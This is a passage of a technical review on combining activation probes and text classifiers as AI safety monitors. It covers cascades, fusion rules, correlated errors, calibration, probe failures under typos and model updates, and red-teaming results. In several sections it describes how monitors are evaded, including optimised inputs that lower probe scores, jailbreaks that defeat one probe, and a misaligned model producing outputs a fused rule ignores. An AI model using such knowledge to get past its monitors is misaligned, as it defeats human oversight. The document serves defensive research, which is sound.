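The probe alone let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, fewer than the extra-small classifier and almost as few as the small one. Averaging the logits of the probe and the small classifier gave the best result, substantially better than either alone. Pairing the two text classifiers brought only a modest gain.

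Cunningham and colleagues explain the difference by how closely the monitors' scores agree. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two monitors rank all cases in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The probe and the small classifier were less correlated than the two text classifiers. As in the worked example with two monitors, the less correlated pair gained more from averaging.

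### Limits of the experiment

Each pair's combined score was the weighted average $\alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$, with $\alpha$ chosen to minimise successful attacks on the test set itself. This makes every pair look somewhat better than it would on new data. The effect is probably small, since $\alpha$ is a single number fitted to thousands of exchanges and equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier. The pair of text classifiers was tuned in the same way, so tuning is unlikely to explain why it gained less.

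A more serious limit is that the red-teamers weren't attacking the probe. They were probably up against text classifiers, in which case they would have looked for prompts that text classifiers miss. A different kind of monitor, such as the probe, would then look unusually good on their attacks, and its scores would agree less with those of the text classifiers. The probe might add much less on a test set produced by attackers who faced both.

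The probe was also trained on another text classifier's scores, so it could have learned that classifier's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that training on the original yes-or-no labels from their synthetic data gave similar performance, so the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on copying the classifier. They don't report whether changing the labels affected the correlation.

The correlation pools harmful and harmless replies, so it doesn't measure conditional independence. Noise also lowers a monitor's correlation with any other signal, so a low correlation is useful only if the monitor detects harm well, as this probe did.

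Monitors with equal false positive rates on WildChat may have different rates on other data. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so a chemist might get more refusals than the 0.1% rate on WildChat implies.

The experiment didn't test what happens when one monitor becomes noisy, is attacked separately or has its scores shifted, so it doesn't show whether the average would collapse under attack as it did in the worked example.

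### Cascades that beat their stronger monitor

Cunningham and colleagues tested a cascade that ran the small classifier only on exchanges with a high probe score, then averaged the probe and classifier logits for those exchanges. Fewer attacks succeeded against the cascade than against the small classifier alone, and the cascade used about a hundredth of the compute.

Pairing a probe that uses little compute with a language model that uses more is a recent idea in this field; *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) claims the first such cascade for monitoring. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues let a low-compute first stage clear every prompt below its threshold and had the largest classifier alone judge the rest, without averaging the two scores. In tests on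 about 6,500 harmful prompts about biological weapons, this cascade did slightly better at some settings than the largest classifier did when run on every prompt. That is surprising because the first stage can only let prompts through.

They think this happens because the two monitors' errors are uncorrelated. The first stage then clears many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged by mistake, and few harmful ones that it would have caught. In the worked example, monitor A clears every case that scores below 0, including half of the harmless ones. Monitor B can then flag 2% of the remaining harmless cases while keeping the overall false positive rate at 1%, so its threshold falls from 2.33 to 2.05. A passes 98% of harmful cases to B, which catches 48% of them, for a recall of 47% compared with 37% for B alone.

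In the same calculation, if the first stage, A, can no longer tell harmful cases from harmless ones, it passes on only half of the harmful cases and recall drops to 24%. If an attacker pushes A's mean score on harmful cases down to −2, recall is 1%, however well B works. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues similarly warn that a gain on a fixed test set may not hold against attackers who learn to avoid triggering the first stage.

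Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a classifier. The probe alone had a weighted error rate of 2.64%, and Flash alone had 2.04%. A cascade that sent about 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error rate than either, but the error bars overlap, so the improvement could be due to chance. The cost saving is more certain. A cascade that had a lower error rate than Flash on the test data cost about a fiftieth as much to run.

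### Estimating the likelihood ratio from data

Averaging logits is the best rule only under certain assumptions, including that the monitors' errors are independent and their scores are correctly scaled. With enough labelled cases, a developer can instead estimate how strongly each *pair* of scores indicates harm. Hua, Baskerville and colleagues (2025) developed a method for doing this and for choosing when to run the second monitor within a cost limit.

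Their example combines a probe with a black-box monitor, which has access only to the text the model writes. The aim is to catch misaligned outputs, in which the model works against its developers' intentions, by sending them for an audit, such as human review. The system may spend an average of at most $1 per harmless output. The probe costs a millionth of a dollar to run, and the black-box monitor costs $1.

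The first step is to estimate the likelihood ratio with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped curve on every labelled case and adds the curves up. If $(a_i, b_i)$ are the two monitors' scores for case $i$ and $K_h$ is a curve of width $h$, the estimated log likelihood ratio is

$$\ln\frac{\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i \in \text{harmful}} K_h(a-a_i,\; b-b_i)}{\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{j \in \text{harmless}} K_h(a-a_j,\; b-b_j)}$$

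where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless cases. This is a form of stacking. Because it works with pairs of scores, it takes account of correlation between the monitors, which adding two separate ratios would ignore. For cases that only the probe has scored, the method uses the probe's ratio alone.

The second step is a brute-force search over many ranges of probe scores for which to call the black-box monitor. For each range, the method calculates the money left for audits and, following the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flags the outputs with the highest ratios until the money runs out. It keeps the range with the highest recall.

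The best range in the example runs from −0.01 to 2.18. It contains 19.6% of harmless outputs, so the black-box monitor costs about 20 cents per harmless output on average. The remaining 80 cents pay for auditing 4% of harmless outputs, which lets the system audit everything with a log likelihood ratio above −0.32 and catch 93.7% of misaligned outputs.

The recall isn't comparable with Anthropic's results because it was measured at a 4% false positive rate, forty times the rate Anthropic allowed. A 4% rate might be acceptable for a team of reviewers, but not for a filter that blocks replies.

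The figures also limit the recall the system could achieve if the probe stopped detecting misaligned outputs. About 20% of harmless outputs fall in the middle range, and no more than about 4% lie above it, since the system audits those at once. The remaining outputs, at least 76%, score below −0.01, where the system stops without calling the second monitor. If the probe began to score misaligned outputs like harmless ones, the system would miss at least 76% of them, so recall could not exceed about 24% even with a perfect black-box monitor.

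The fitted boundary may not generalise. With narrow curves, chance clusters in the data can make the estimated ratio fall as a score rises, so the system might audit an output with moderately high scores and ignore one with higher scores. This could work on the fitting data but fail in deployment, where the traffic may differ. A model that tries to avoid detection could also learn to produce outputs with the high scores that the system ignores.

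Raising the curves' widths from below 0.32 to 0.8 made the boundary smooth and monotone, meaning that a higher score never turns an audit into a pass. Recall fell by only 0.6 percentage points, from 93.79% to 93.19%.

Both figures were measured on the data used to fit the boundary, so they show that smoothing loses little performance on that data, but not that the smoother boundary generalises. Monotonicity removes the most obvious way to exploit the rule, but it also rules out a useful correction from the worked example, where subtracting part of a blind monitor's score cancelled some of the healthy monitor's error. It also doesn't help with outputs that a blind probe clears before the second monitor runs.

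### Evidence on shared errors

How much all these designs help depends on whether probes and text classifiers miss the same cases. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that probes' errors are uncorrelated with those of text classifiers. This is the most favourable finding; Anthropic found only that a probe correlated less with a text classifier than another text classifier did.

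Kramár and colleagues report results separately for five kinds of cyberattack request. The table shows the percentage of each kind that their chosen probe and two prompted language models missed.

| Kind of attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8.6 | 16.0 | 8.6 |
| Very long prompts | 6.1 | 13.4 | 3.0 |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 13.5 | 20.9 | 26.3 |
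| Known jailbreaks | 8.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 20.7 | 33.9 | 42.5 |

The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks and long attacks than Flash, and Flash missed fewer conversations and stories, so each catches some inputs the other misses. Part of the difference may come from how often each flags inputs in general, since Flash flagged 14% of short harmless cybersecurity questions and the probe flagged 7%. All three monitors did worst on the stories.

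Error rates like these don't show whether the monitors missed the same prompts. If Flash and the probe erred independently on the stories, about 9% would get past both. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, 21% would get past both, and the probe would catch none of the stories Flash missed.

Two monitors with different inputs can still have correlated errors, because some cases may be hard for any monitor. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) tested monitors that predict how a model behaves when its prompt contains a hint. Every predictor, including those that read activations, did worse on questions where rewording changed the model's answer. The AUROC of one simple predictor, which uses how strongly the model prefers its original answer over the alternatives, was up to 0.275 lower on those questions.

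Researchers have measured correlation more thoroughly among language models that act as judges, which is relevant because many text classifiers are themselves language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) correlated the errors of nine judges and found an average of 0.39 between pairs. It converts this into an effective number of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

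where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation. Nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

For two monitors the formula gives $2/(1+\bar\phi)$, which is the quantity under the square root in the earlier formula for recall. If the scores of monitors A and B had a correlation of 0.39, they would be worth 1.44 independent monitors, and their average would catch 53% of harmful cases instead of 69%. This only roughly indicates the size of the loss, because the judges' figure of 0.39 is a correlation between right and wrong verdicts, not scores.

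*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that varying the judges' model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Ten judges that compared pairs of replies were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they had the same developer or base architecture, or if both were accurate overall. If the pattern holds for safety monitors, upgrading two text classifiers to better models from the same company could make their errors more alike.

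These studies support pairing a text classifier with a probe instead of a second text classifier, but they don't measure how independent the probe would be of the text classifier. A linear probe is a much simpler classifier than a language model, but its inputs are a language model's activations, and that model often comes from the same developer as the text classifier.

### Comparing fusion designs directly

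*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem et al., 2026) tested two fusion rules on the same pair of monitors. Both monitors are linear probes on diffusion language models. Such a model starts with a reply made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps, so it has activations for the reply before the reply contains any words. One probe reads the activations of the prompt, and the other reads those of the blank reply.

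They combined the probes with an OR rule and with a weighted average of probabilities,

$$s = \lambda p_P + (1-\lambda) p_R$$

where $p_P$ is the prompt probe's probability of harm, $p_R$ is the reply probe's and $\lambda$ is the weight on the prompt probe. They chose $\lambda$ and the threshold on validation data.

The table gives results in percent for the model LLaDA-8B. The first column averages nine sets of harmful requests, most of them jailbreaks. DIJA is a jailbreak that mixes text with blanks for the model to fill in. The last column covers harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

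| Design | Successful attacks | Successful DIJA attacks | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 63.3 | 97.1 | 12.2 |
| Prompt probe | 11.3 | 63.4 | 12.2 |
| Reply probe | 11.6 | 6.3 | 20.0 |
| OR rule | 3.7 | 6.3 | 20.0 |
| Weighted average | 3.3 | 8.6 | 15.6 |

DIJA is close to a measured example of single-source failure in language-model monitors, because it defeats the prompt probe in most cases and leaves the reply probe largely intact. Both fused designs kept nearly all of the reply probe's protection. The average probably held up because it combines probabilities, so a failed prompt probe can lower the sum by at most $\lambda$. The reply probe can then still raise an alarm by itself as long as the threshold is below $1-\lambda$. If the average used logits instead, a failed prompt probe could lower the score by any amount.

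On another model, Dream-7B, DIJA also weakened the reply probe, and 44.0% of attacks got past it. The OR rule reduced this to 37.1%, and averaging the scores reduced it to 22.9%. Averaging can catch more attacks than the OR rule because two moderately high scores can trigger an alarm together when neither is high enough alone.

The probes also missed many of the same attacks. ReNeLLM hides a request in a piece of code, a table or a story. The unprotected LLaDA-8B complied with every ReNeLLM attack, so any attack that succeeded against the monitored model must have escaped the monitor. The prompt probe missed 23.3% of these attacks and the reply probe missed 39.4%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 9.2%, but the OR rule missed 18.9%, about twice as many. The pair still missed fewer attacks than either probe alone, but the improvement was much smaller than independent errors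 would have given.

The comparison doesn't settle which rule is better. Hazimeh and colleagues tuned a new threshold for the average, while the OR rule used each probe's existing decision, so the two designs had different false positive rates. The average refused fewer of the dangerous-sounding questions on LLaDA-8B but slightly more ordinary ones (0.74% compared with 0.56%). The attacks were also not designed for these monitors. When an attacker could see the fused score and rewrite the prompt over nine rounds, 11.1% of harmful requests succeeded.

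No published experiment appears to compare late fusion with a single classifier trained on both a model's activations and features of the text. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports separate results for the two kinds of input on a different task, predicting when a language model will be misled by shortcuts in physics questions. A probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.766, compared with 0.705 for nine features from outside the activations and 0.646 for a classifier that read the model's answer and reasons. The test used only 135 groups of questions, and the 95% intervals for similar probes are about 0.16 wide, so this order is uncertain. Separate results also can't show which way of combining the inputs works better.

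Some evidence favours early fusion for monitors that read only text. Red-teamers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in Anthropic's exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together, than in an earlier system with separate input and output classifiers. But the exchange classifier also used a larger model to check replies, so joining the inputs may not account for all of the improvement.

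## How probes and text classifiers become unreliable

In the simplest form of late fusion, the system adds the two monitors' logits with fixed weights and compares the sum with a threshold:

$$s = w_P z_P + w_T z_T, \qquad \text{alarm if } s > t$$

Here $z_P$ is the probe's logit and $z_T$ the text classifier's. A fault can change either logit, make the weights unsuitable or leave the threshold $t$ in the wrong place. Researchers have measured such faults in language-model monitors, but nearly always one monitor at a time. Claims about $s$ are therefore inferences unless they come with a measurement of a fused system.

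### Typos near the token a probe reads

Typing errors rarely change how a language model interprets a message. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested whether typing errors change what a probe detects. When asked for the capital of "Crance", Llama-3.1-8B replied that the user probably meant France and gave the right answer. But the activation vector at the end of the message pointed 44° away from the vector for the correctly spelled question.

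The angle matters because a linear probe's score depends on the vector's direction. If the vector has length $R$ and turns by an angle $\theta$ without changing length, and $\lVert w\rVert$ is the size of the probe's weights, the score can change by at most

$$|\Delta z_P| \le 2\,\lVert w\rVert\, R\,\sin(\theta/2)$$

David and colleagues replaced single letters with neighbouring keys in 100 prompts. The vector at the token containing the typo turned by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer, and its length hardly changed. The effect faded to below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. For example, a typo ten tokens before the end of a message turned the final vector by only 4.7°. By the formula, a turn of 44° could move the score about nine times as far as a turn of 4.7°.

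Many probes read only the last token of the user's message, so typos just before it do the most damage. David and colleagues trained a linear probe of this kind to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. They made an average of 3.3 small edits to each test prompt, most near the end. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, although AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. Resetting the threshold doesn't help, because the 85.4% was already measured at the threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on the misspelled prompts. If the scores followed normal distributions like those in the worked example, the typos would have moved the harmful and harmless scores closer by about 0.9 standard deviations.

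A more complex classifier reading the same token lost about as much recall as the linear one. Reading more tokens worked better, but the best way to combine them depended on where the typos were. The table shows how many percentage points of recall each probe lost at a 1% false positive rate.

| What the probe reads | Typos mostly near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
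| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, equally weighted | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, weighted by learned attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, using the highest values | 0.5 | 3.9 |

An equal average dilutes a few disturbed tokens but can't ignore them when they are everywhere. Learned attention can give them less weight.

Two repairs make the single-token probe more reliable without replacing it. Training it on misspelled prompts raised recall on the edited test prompts from 85.4% to 93.8%. Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and reading the probe at the end of that text, where the effect of the typos has mostly faded, raised recall to 98.7%. The system discards the extra text before the model replies, so the reply doesn't change. The extra computing took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request.

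Unfamiliar data hurt the probes much more than typos did. When David and colleagues tested the probes on datasets left out of training, AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 before they added any errors. The extra text helped here too, but it raised recall at a 1% false positive rate only from 38.9% to 47.2% on the seven left-out datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts.

In a fused score, typos would lower $z_P$ on many harmful prompts. They might also change $z_T$, since the text classifier reads the same misspelled words, but David and colleagues didn't test a text classifier. If both logits fall, this is a common-cause failure, and the text classifier offers less protection than its accuracy on clean text suggests. A combined-feature classifier would receive the same disturbed activations, but a developer could train it on misspelled examples so that it relied more on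 the less affected input.

### Frozen probes on an updated model

A probe can also fail when the traffic stays the same. Developers often compress a model or train it further after building its probes, and this can change the activations the probes read. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured the effect on linear probes for two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, or personal information, or to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar. Duan trained them at six layers of the original models, then tested the unchanged probes after up to twelve different model updates. Repeating this with different samples of training data gave 2,520 results.

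Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, did little harm to the probes. The median loss of AUROC was between 0.002 and 0.006, depending on the type of quantization, and no probe fell below 0.70, which Duan treats as the minimum for a usable monitor. Fine-tuning did much more harm. With LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the model's weights, 43% of probes lost at least 0.05 of AUROC and 14% fell below 0.70. Fine-tuning a quantized model caused 54% of probes to lose at least 0.05.

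Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Across all updates, 57% of them lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the probes for unsafe requests. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which could alter the activations those probes depend on.

AUROC understated the damage at low false positive rates. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 AUROC, but their recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points. The recall figure is rough because each test contained at most about 150 harmless examples, so the 1% threshold depended on one or two of them.

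New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was mostly still in the activations. The frozen probes had failed because the direction that separated the two classes had moved.

This also makes repair possible without new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. If $\phi'(x)$ is the updated model's activation for prompt $x$, $A$ the map and $h$ the frozen probe, the repaired score is

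$$z_P = h\big(A\,\phi'(x)\big)$$

In a separate test, 111 of 216 cases needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but many probes did much better. Probes for personal information, for example, returned to AUROCs between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. A developer would still have to check recall at the intended threshold, which AUROC doesn't measure. The method also requires access to the old model or its stored activations.

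Rechecking every probe after every update takes time, so Duan tested whether a developer could predict which probes would fail. The predictor used facts available before the update, such as the type of update, the probe's layer and original accuracy, and how well its activations separated the classes. On a family of updates it hadn't been trained on, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. Using the predictor to choose which 30% of probes to recheck caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses than simpler ways of choosing. On a new model, the predictor was barely better than a table (correlations of 0.67 and 0.64), probably because it had only one other model to learn from.

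A model update changes the probe's $z_P$ but leaves the text classifier's $z_T$ unchanged for the same text, so it is close to a pure single-source failure. This is an inference, because Duan did not test a fused system, and $z_T$ could change indirectly if the updated model writes in a different style. With late fusion, a developer can repair the probe separately, then reset the weights and threshold. A combined-feature classifier would need either retraining or the same map applied to its activation inputs.

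A second probe gives less protection. Zenity Labs' post *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't* suggests running several probes on one stored encoding of the prompt, each after its own added text, which might save computation. But they would all read activations from the same model, so one round of fine-tuning could make them fail together.

### An attack on the probe alone

In a prompt injection, someone hides or inserts instructions to make a model ignore those of its developer. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect these attacks on Qwen3-4B, which they had instructed to act as a company's customer-service agent. They placed the probe at layer 24 of 36 after finding that this layer strongly influenced whether the model obeyed the injected instructions. When they replaced the layer's activations with the average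 from runs in which the model had resisted an attack, the model stopped obeying those instructions in about 92% of cases.

The choice of layer affected how well the probe detected disguised injections. On one kind of altered spelling, a probe at the first layer caught only 13% of injections, while the layer-24 probe caught all of them, along with every injection disguised in four other ways. In a test with harmless questions that contained words typical of injections, the layer-24 probe had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.709 for a publicly available text classifier.

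Wen and colleagues simulated an attacker with full access to the model and probe, who optimised an input to lower the probe's score while keeping the model compliant. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.48. The text classifier's recall on the same attack fell only from 0.625 to 0.600.

This is direct evidence that an attack on one language-model monitor can leave another almost unaffected. But that doesn't mean the two monitors' errors are independent. Under attack, the probe missed 52.5% of cases and the text classifier missed 40%. If these misses were independent, 21% of cases would get past both monitors, and an OR rule would catch 79%. If the misses overlapped as much as possible, the OR rule would catch 60%, and if they didn't overlap at all, it would catch everything. Wen and colleagues didn't combine the monitors or report how often both missed the same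 case, so any of these results is possible. The OR rule's false positive rate would be between 5% and 10% unless the developer raised the thresholds.

The attack lowers $z_P$ on harmful cases and barely affects $z_T$. The damage to a weighted average would depend on how far $z_P$ fell, which recall doesn't measure. A logit just below the alarm threshold and one far below it both count as misses, but only the second would outweigh a strong warning from the text classifier. Averaging could therefore fail about as badly as in the worked example, or do much better.

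The result comes from one model and one text classifier. The paper doesn't state how many prompts were attacked. All the recall figures are consistent with a test of 40 prompts, in which case the text classifier detected just one fewer under attack. The classifier was also weak before the attack, missing 37.5% of ordinary injections. A better classifier might rely on some of the same features as the probe, which might make an attack on the probe transfer more easily. Wen and colleagues didn't test an attack designed for the text classifier.

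An attacker who targets both monitors has to find an input that lowers both scores and still makes the model obey. That is probably harder than defeating the probe alone, but this experiment can't show how much harder. Its attacker had no reason to lower the text classifier's score, so the small change in that score is weak evidence of how well the classifier would resist a deliberate attack. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) mentions in passing that activations can also be optimised to evade a monitor.

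### Overconfident text classifiers

A common measure of how far a classifier's probabilities are off is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into groups by confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were correct, and averages the differences:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of cases in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report an average error of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate text classifiers they tested, and 0.088 for their own, LLaDA-Guard.

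Unlike most text classifiers, which read a message and predict a label, LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and measures how well it can restore them when told that the text is unsafe, and again when told that it is safe. Its score is the difference between the two log probabilities. This score estimates the log likelihood ratio, which in theory is the quantity to add when combining two independent monitors.

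Poor calibration matters most when a developer uses a fixed threshold. On ToxicChat, a set of chatbot prompts, the largest version of Qwen3Guard was better than LLaDA-Guard at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. But when both flagged every prompt they gave more than a 50% probability of being harmful, Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 69 out of 100 and LLaDA-Guard had 78. A better threshold might have put Qwen3Guard ahead.

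The average error covers all confidence levels, so it can't show whether a classifier is well calibrated at the very low false positive rates a filter needs. The probability that a text is harmful also depends on how common harm is. LLaDA-Guard treats safe and unsafe texts as equally common. If it correctly gives a text a 90% probability of harm on that basis, the evidence favours harm by 9 to 1. In traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence implies a probability of about 0.09%.

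Overconfidence makes $z_T$ too large in a fused score. Temperature scaling corrects this if the classifier exaggerates all its logits by the same factor, but not if its overconfidence depends on the content. Lek and colleagues showed several text classifiers prompts a few words at a time and found that the predicted probability of harm often jumped when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even if the request was about a fictional character. Dividing every logit by a constant would shrink these errors but also weaken correct warnings. Lek and colleagues tested the classifiers separately, so these effects on fusion are inferred.

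### Probes compared at the same false positive rate

Mishra and colleagues compared probes and text classifiers on 15 language models, using 2,248 requests that they had reworded so that harmful ones looked harmless or harmless ones looked dangerous. For each model, they gave all monitors equal false-alarm rates by setting each threshold so that the monitor flagged the same share of harmless requests as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%.

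The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on data similar to their training examples, but every monitor missed most of the reworded harmful requests. The table gives the median percentage caught across the 15 models.

| Monitor | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32 |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 23 |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44 |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 32 |
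| Text classifier using word frequencies | 24 |
| Text classifier using sentence embeddings | 33 |
| Llama Guard 3, a separately trained text classifier | 40 |

The existing monitor Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. Reading the activations at the last token before the reply, instead of at the end of the user's request, nearly doubled its recall. But Mishra and colleagues found that at the later token it mostly measured whether the model was about to refuse. They showed this by comparing requests that one model refused and another answered. Each model's score tended to match its own decision, whereas a monitor that measured only the harmfulness of the request would tend to give the same result for both models.

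Part of the higher recall also came from how the study counted refusals. It searched replies for set phrases, which misses partial refusals and those worded unusually. Of 135 replies to harmful requests that were counted as answers by this method and then checked, only 13 gave harmful help.

These results give mixed support for pairing a probe with a text classifier. A probe just before the reply may fail on the same persuasive requests that get past the model's own safeguards, because $z_P$ and the chance of refusal fall together. A probe at the end of the request depends much less on the model's decision, but overall it did no better than a text classifier trained on the same examples. It did do better on persuasive requests after training on 2,000 examples of each class, so the two monitors may complement each other on such requests. Mishra and colleagues didn't test combined scores or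 measure whether the monitors missed the same requests.

### From scores to alarms

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested fused monitors. Gao trained one monitor on information visible in the conversation, another on activations, and a stacked model on the scores of both. In three tasks, the monitors had to recognise high-stakes requests, predict whether a model would refuse, and predict whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction it had just received from one of its tools. The third task was based on a set of tests called AgentDojo. Gao set all thresholds on separate data. Each cell gives the false positive rate and then recall, both in percent.

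| Task | Target false positive rate | Visible information | Probe | Both, stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 5 | 0.3 / 38 | 1.0 / 50 | 0.7 / 64 |
| Refusals | 5 | 4.7 / 61 | 1.8 / 72 | 2.4 / 72 |
| Malicious instructions | 10 | 20.0 / 58 | 18.7 / 53 | 20.0 / 58 |

Stacking clearly helped with high-stakes requests but did not improve on the probe's recall on refusals. On malicious instructions, all three monitors produced about twice as many false alarms as intended. Gao calculates that if the data used to set the threshold had matched the test data, the probe would have had only about a 0.2% chance of producing so many. The fault in the fused monitor was therefore in its threshold $t$, and it was measured rather than inferred. Adding a second monitor gave no protection because both had the same problem. The sample was small, however, with 75 cases for measuring false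 alarms and 38 for recall.

A high AUROC did not ensure good recall. In the same set of tests, another probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts at a task, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out an attack.

Gao also shows that the false positive rate depends on what counts as one case. If a monitor checks $n$ harmless steps and each has an independent probability $p$ of causing a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

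$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate per step and its errors are independent, a ten-step conversation has a 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Even at 0.1% per exchange, a conversation of 50 exchanges has a 4.9% chance. Errors within a conversation are probably correlated, which would lower these figures. A developer who wants to limit how many conversations the system interrupts should therefore set the threshold using whole conversations rather than single steps.

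### What harmless traffic can correct

Wrong thresholds are comparatively easy to fix because harmless examples are plentiful. Suppose a developer scores $m$ independent harmless cases and places the threshold at the highest score. The true false positive rate can exceed a target $\alpha$ only if all $m$ cases happened to score below the level that a share $\alpha$ of harmless traffic exceeds. The probability of this is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep it below 5%, the developer needs

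$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

This gives 59 cases for a target of 5%, as Gao calculates. The same formula gives 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. A busy service could collect this many cases quickly, and using more would let the developer choose a lower threshold with the same confidence. If the developer fuses the monitors' scores, it should apply the calculation to the combined scores.

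The guarantee covers only traffic that resembles the calibration examples. Mishra and colleagues set a probe's threshold using harmless requests that contained alarming words. At that threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, although the model refused only 4% of them. A new group of users could cause similar errors even if the developer calibrated the system correctly.

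Operators cannot measure recall from harmless traffic, because recall depends only on how harmful cases score. As the worked example showed, a loss of recall also barely changes the total number of alarms, because harmful cases are so rare. An operator who adjusts the threshold to keep that total constant would hide the loss completely.

Having people review every alarm would reveal more. Suppose 100 of every million exchanges are harmful, the false positive rate is 0.1% and recall falls from 90% to 30%. Confirmed harmful cases would fall from 90 to 30, but they would also fall if fewer people made harmful requests. Reviewers could look for missed cases by reading random unflagged exchanges, but with 70 missed cases among about 999,000 unflagged exchanges, they would have to read around 14,000 for each one they found.

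A second monitor can make it easier to detect a drop in the probe's recall if both run on all traffic. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 harmful cases among the text classifier's alarms. If the probe used to flag 45 of every 60 such cases and now flags 15, its recall has probably fallen, even if the total amount of harmful traffic has changed. This reasoning follows from probability, not from any of these studies. When the monitors tend to miss the same cases, the method overestimates the probe's recall, and it can't find cases that both miss. It also fails in a cascade that runs the text classifier only on exchanges the probe has flagged, because the probe's misses never reach the classifier.

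## Red-teaming and live traffic

Operators can't learn from harmless traffic how many harmful exchanges their monitors miss, so developers also pay people to attack their systems. Cunningham and colleagues report results for four versions of Anthropic's safeguards. One had separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply, and another had a single classifier that read both. These two versions seem to provide the closest thing to a field comparison of late and early fusion for language-model monitors, although both read only text.

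### Reading the prompt and reply together

The red-teamers tried to find one prompting strategy that would make the model answer all eight questions they were given about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The maximum bounty was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Language models graded each answer against a list of key points drawn from an unprotected model's answers. A strategy counted as a serious vulnerability if, on more than five questions, it produced answers that scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's.

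In the version with separate monitors, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5 checked the prompt and a smaller one checked the reply. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. The joint version dropped the smaller classifier and ran the Haiku classifier, with no extra training, on both the prompt and the reply as the model wrote it. Red-teamers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, less than half as many per query. Four strategies worked on all eight questions against the separate classifiers, and red-teamers estimated that these took 27 hours on average to find. Only one strategy did the same against the joint classifier, and it took 100 hours.

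In some attacks, such as the riddle about hydrochloric acid, the harm is apparent only when both texts are read together. Classifiers that each read only one text then give two low scores. Many ordinary exchanges produce the same pair of scores, so no rule for combining the scores can distinguish the attack from harmless traffic.

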